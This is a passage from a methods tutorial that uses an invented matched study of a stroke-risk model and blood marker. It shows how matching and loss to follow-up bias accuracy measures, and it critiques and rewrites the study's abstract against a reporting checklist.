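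For a matched study, the diagram should also give the number of eligible controls in each matching group. Here the team chose 120 of 880 older controls and 180 of 7,020 younger ones, so each older control represents 7.3 patients and each younger one represents 39. At the 10% cut-off, the correct model wrongly flags 60 controls, all of them older, for an apparent specificity of 80%. Those 60 represent 440 of the 7,900 completers without the event, which gives a specificity of 94.4%. Readers can make this correction with simple arithmetic if the paper gives the counts by age. It removes the effect of matching but not of dropout, and the true specificity in the full cohort is 91.5%.

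### An abstract, marked up and rewritten

An abstract for the same invented study might read:

> **Accuracy of a machine-learning model and a blood marker for five-year risk**
>
> Background: Early identification of high-risk patients could improve prevention.
>
> Methods: We included 300 patients who had the event and 300 controls matched on age, sex and medical history. We required complete five-year follow-up. We compared the marker alone with an existing model that uses age and the marker.
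>
> Results: Age did not differ between the groups. The model had an AUC of 0.58, a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 80%. The marker alone had an AUC of 0.65 and a positive predictive value of 66%.
>
> Conclusion: Patients with a positive marker have a two-in-three chance of the event. The marker is more accurate than the model and could replace it in routine care.

Collins and colleagues provide a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts. This abstract lacks the source of the data (item 4), the setting and full eligibility criteria (item 5), a named outcome (item 6), confidence intervals (item 11) and a registration number (item 13). It satisfies item 9, the number of participants and events, even though it omits that 10,000 patients were eligible and 1,800 left early. It also omits the date of the blood test, so readers can't rule out temporal bias.

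The abstract contains enough clues to judge the likely direction of most errors:

| Reported result | Probable error | Reason | Full cohort |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 50% of patients had the event | Far too high | The investigators chose one control per case | 6.0% |
| Model's AUC, 0.58 | Too low | Matching prevents the model from benefiting from age | 0.807 |
| Marker's AUC, 0.65 | Too low | Positive markers are more common at older ages | 0.724 |
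| Model's sensitivity, 32% | Unclear | It depends on which future cases left | 53.3% |
| Model's specificity, 80% | Too low | The controls are older than ordinary patients without the event | 91.5% |
| Marker's PPV, 66% | Far too high | The event rate is artificial | 15.1% |
| Marker ranks patients better than the model | Probably wrong | Only the model loses a predictor through matching | Model better by 0.083 |

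The two errors also interact. If nobody had left, matching would have given a specificity of 66.7%. Because many older cases left, the team needed fewer older controls, and the specificity rose to 80%, which happened to be closer to the true value.

Reporting calibration would have exposed the problem. The model predicts about 63 events among these 600 patients, but 300 occurred, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 4.7.

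Rewriting the abstract properly requires a new analysis. Suppose the event is a first stroke and the clinic measured the marker in all 10,000 patients at the index date, so the team had no reason to match. It can weight the completers by age to account for the leavers, then test how the results change if leavers had a higher risk. An adequate version would be:

> **Evaluation of an existing model for five-year stroke risk in adults attending a clinic**
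>
> **Background:** The clinic plans to offer preventive treatment to adults with a five-year stroke risk of at least 10%. **Objective:** We evaluated a model based on age and a blood marker in the patients for whom the clinic would use it. **Methods:** We included all 10,000 adults without a previous stroke who attended during the recruitment period [dates], and calculated their risk at the first visit. The outcome was a first stroke within five years. We assessed discrimination, calibration and positive predictive value. We weighted patients who completed follow-up by age to represent those who left early. In a sensitivity analysis, we assumed that older patients who left had a higher risk than older patients who stayed, by enough to bring the overall five-year stroke rate to the 5.0% to 6.5% found in a registry of similar patients. **Results:** Half of the 2,000 older patients and 10%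 of the 8,000 younger patients left early. We observed 300 strokes among the 8,200 who completed follow-up. After weighting, the AUC was 0.75 (95% CI 0.72 to 0.78), compared with 0.70 for the marker alone. The O/E ratio was 0.73 (0.65 to 0.82), and the positive predictive value at the 10% threshold was 18% (15% to 21%). In the sensitivity analysis, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.82, the O/E ratio 0.83 to 1.08 and the positive predictive value 22% to 32%. **Interpretation:** The model ranked patients better than the marker alone under all these assumptions. We can't determine whether it overestimates risk without tracing the older patients who left. **Registration:** [registry and number].

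If the clinic had measured the marker only in the 600 matched patients, the team could have combined these weights with weights for how the controls were sampled and got the same AUC on average.

The true values are an AUC of 0.807, an O/E ratio of 1.0 and a positive predictive value of 28.6%. All three fall within the ranges from the sensitivity analysis but outside the confidence intervals, which assume that leavers resemble completers of the same age. An abstract that gave only the weighted results would have met the checklist's requirement for confidence intervals but misled readers about all three scores.
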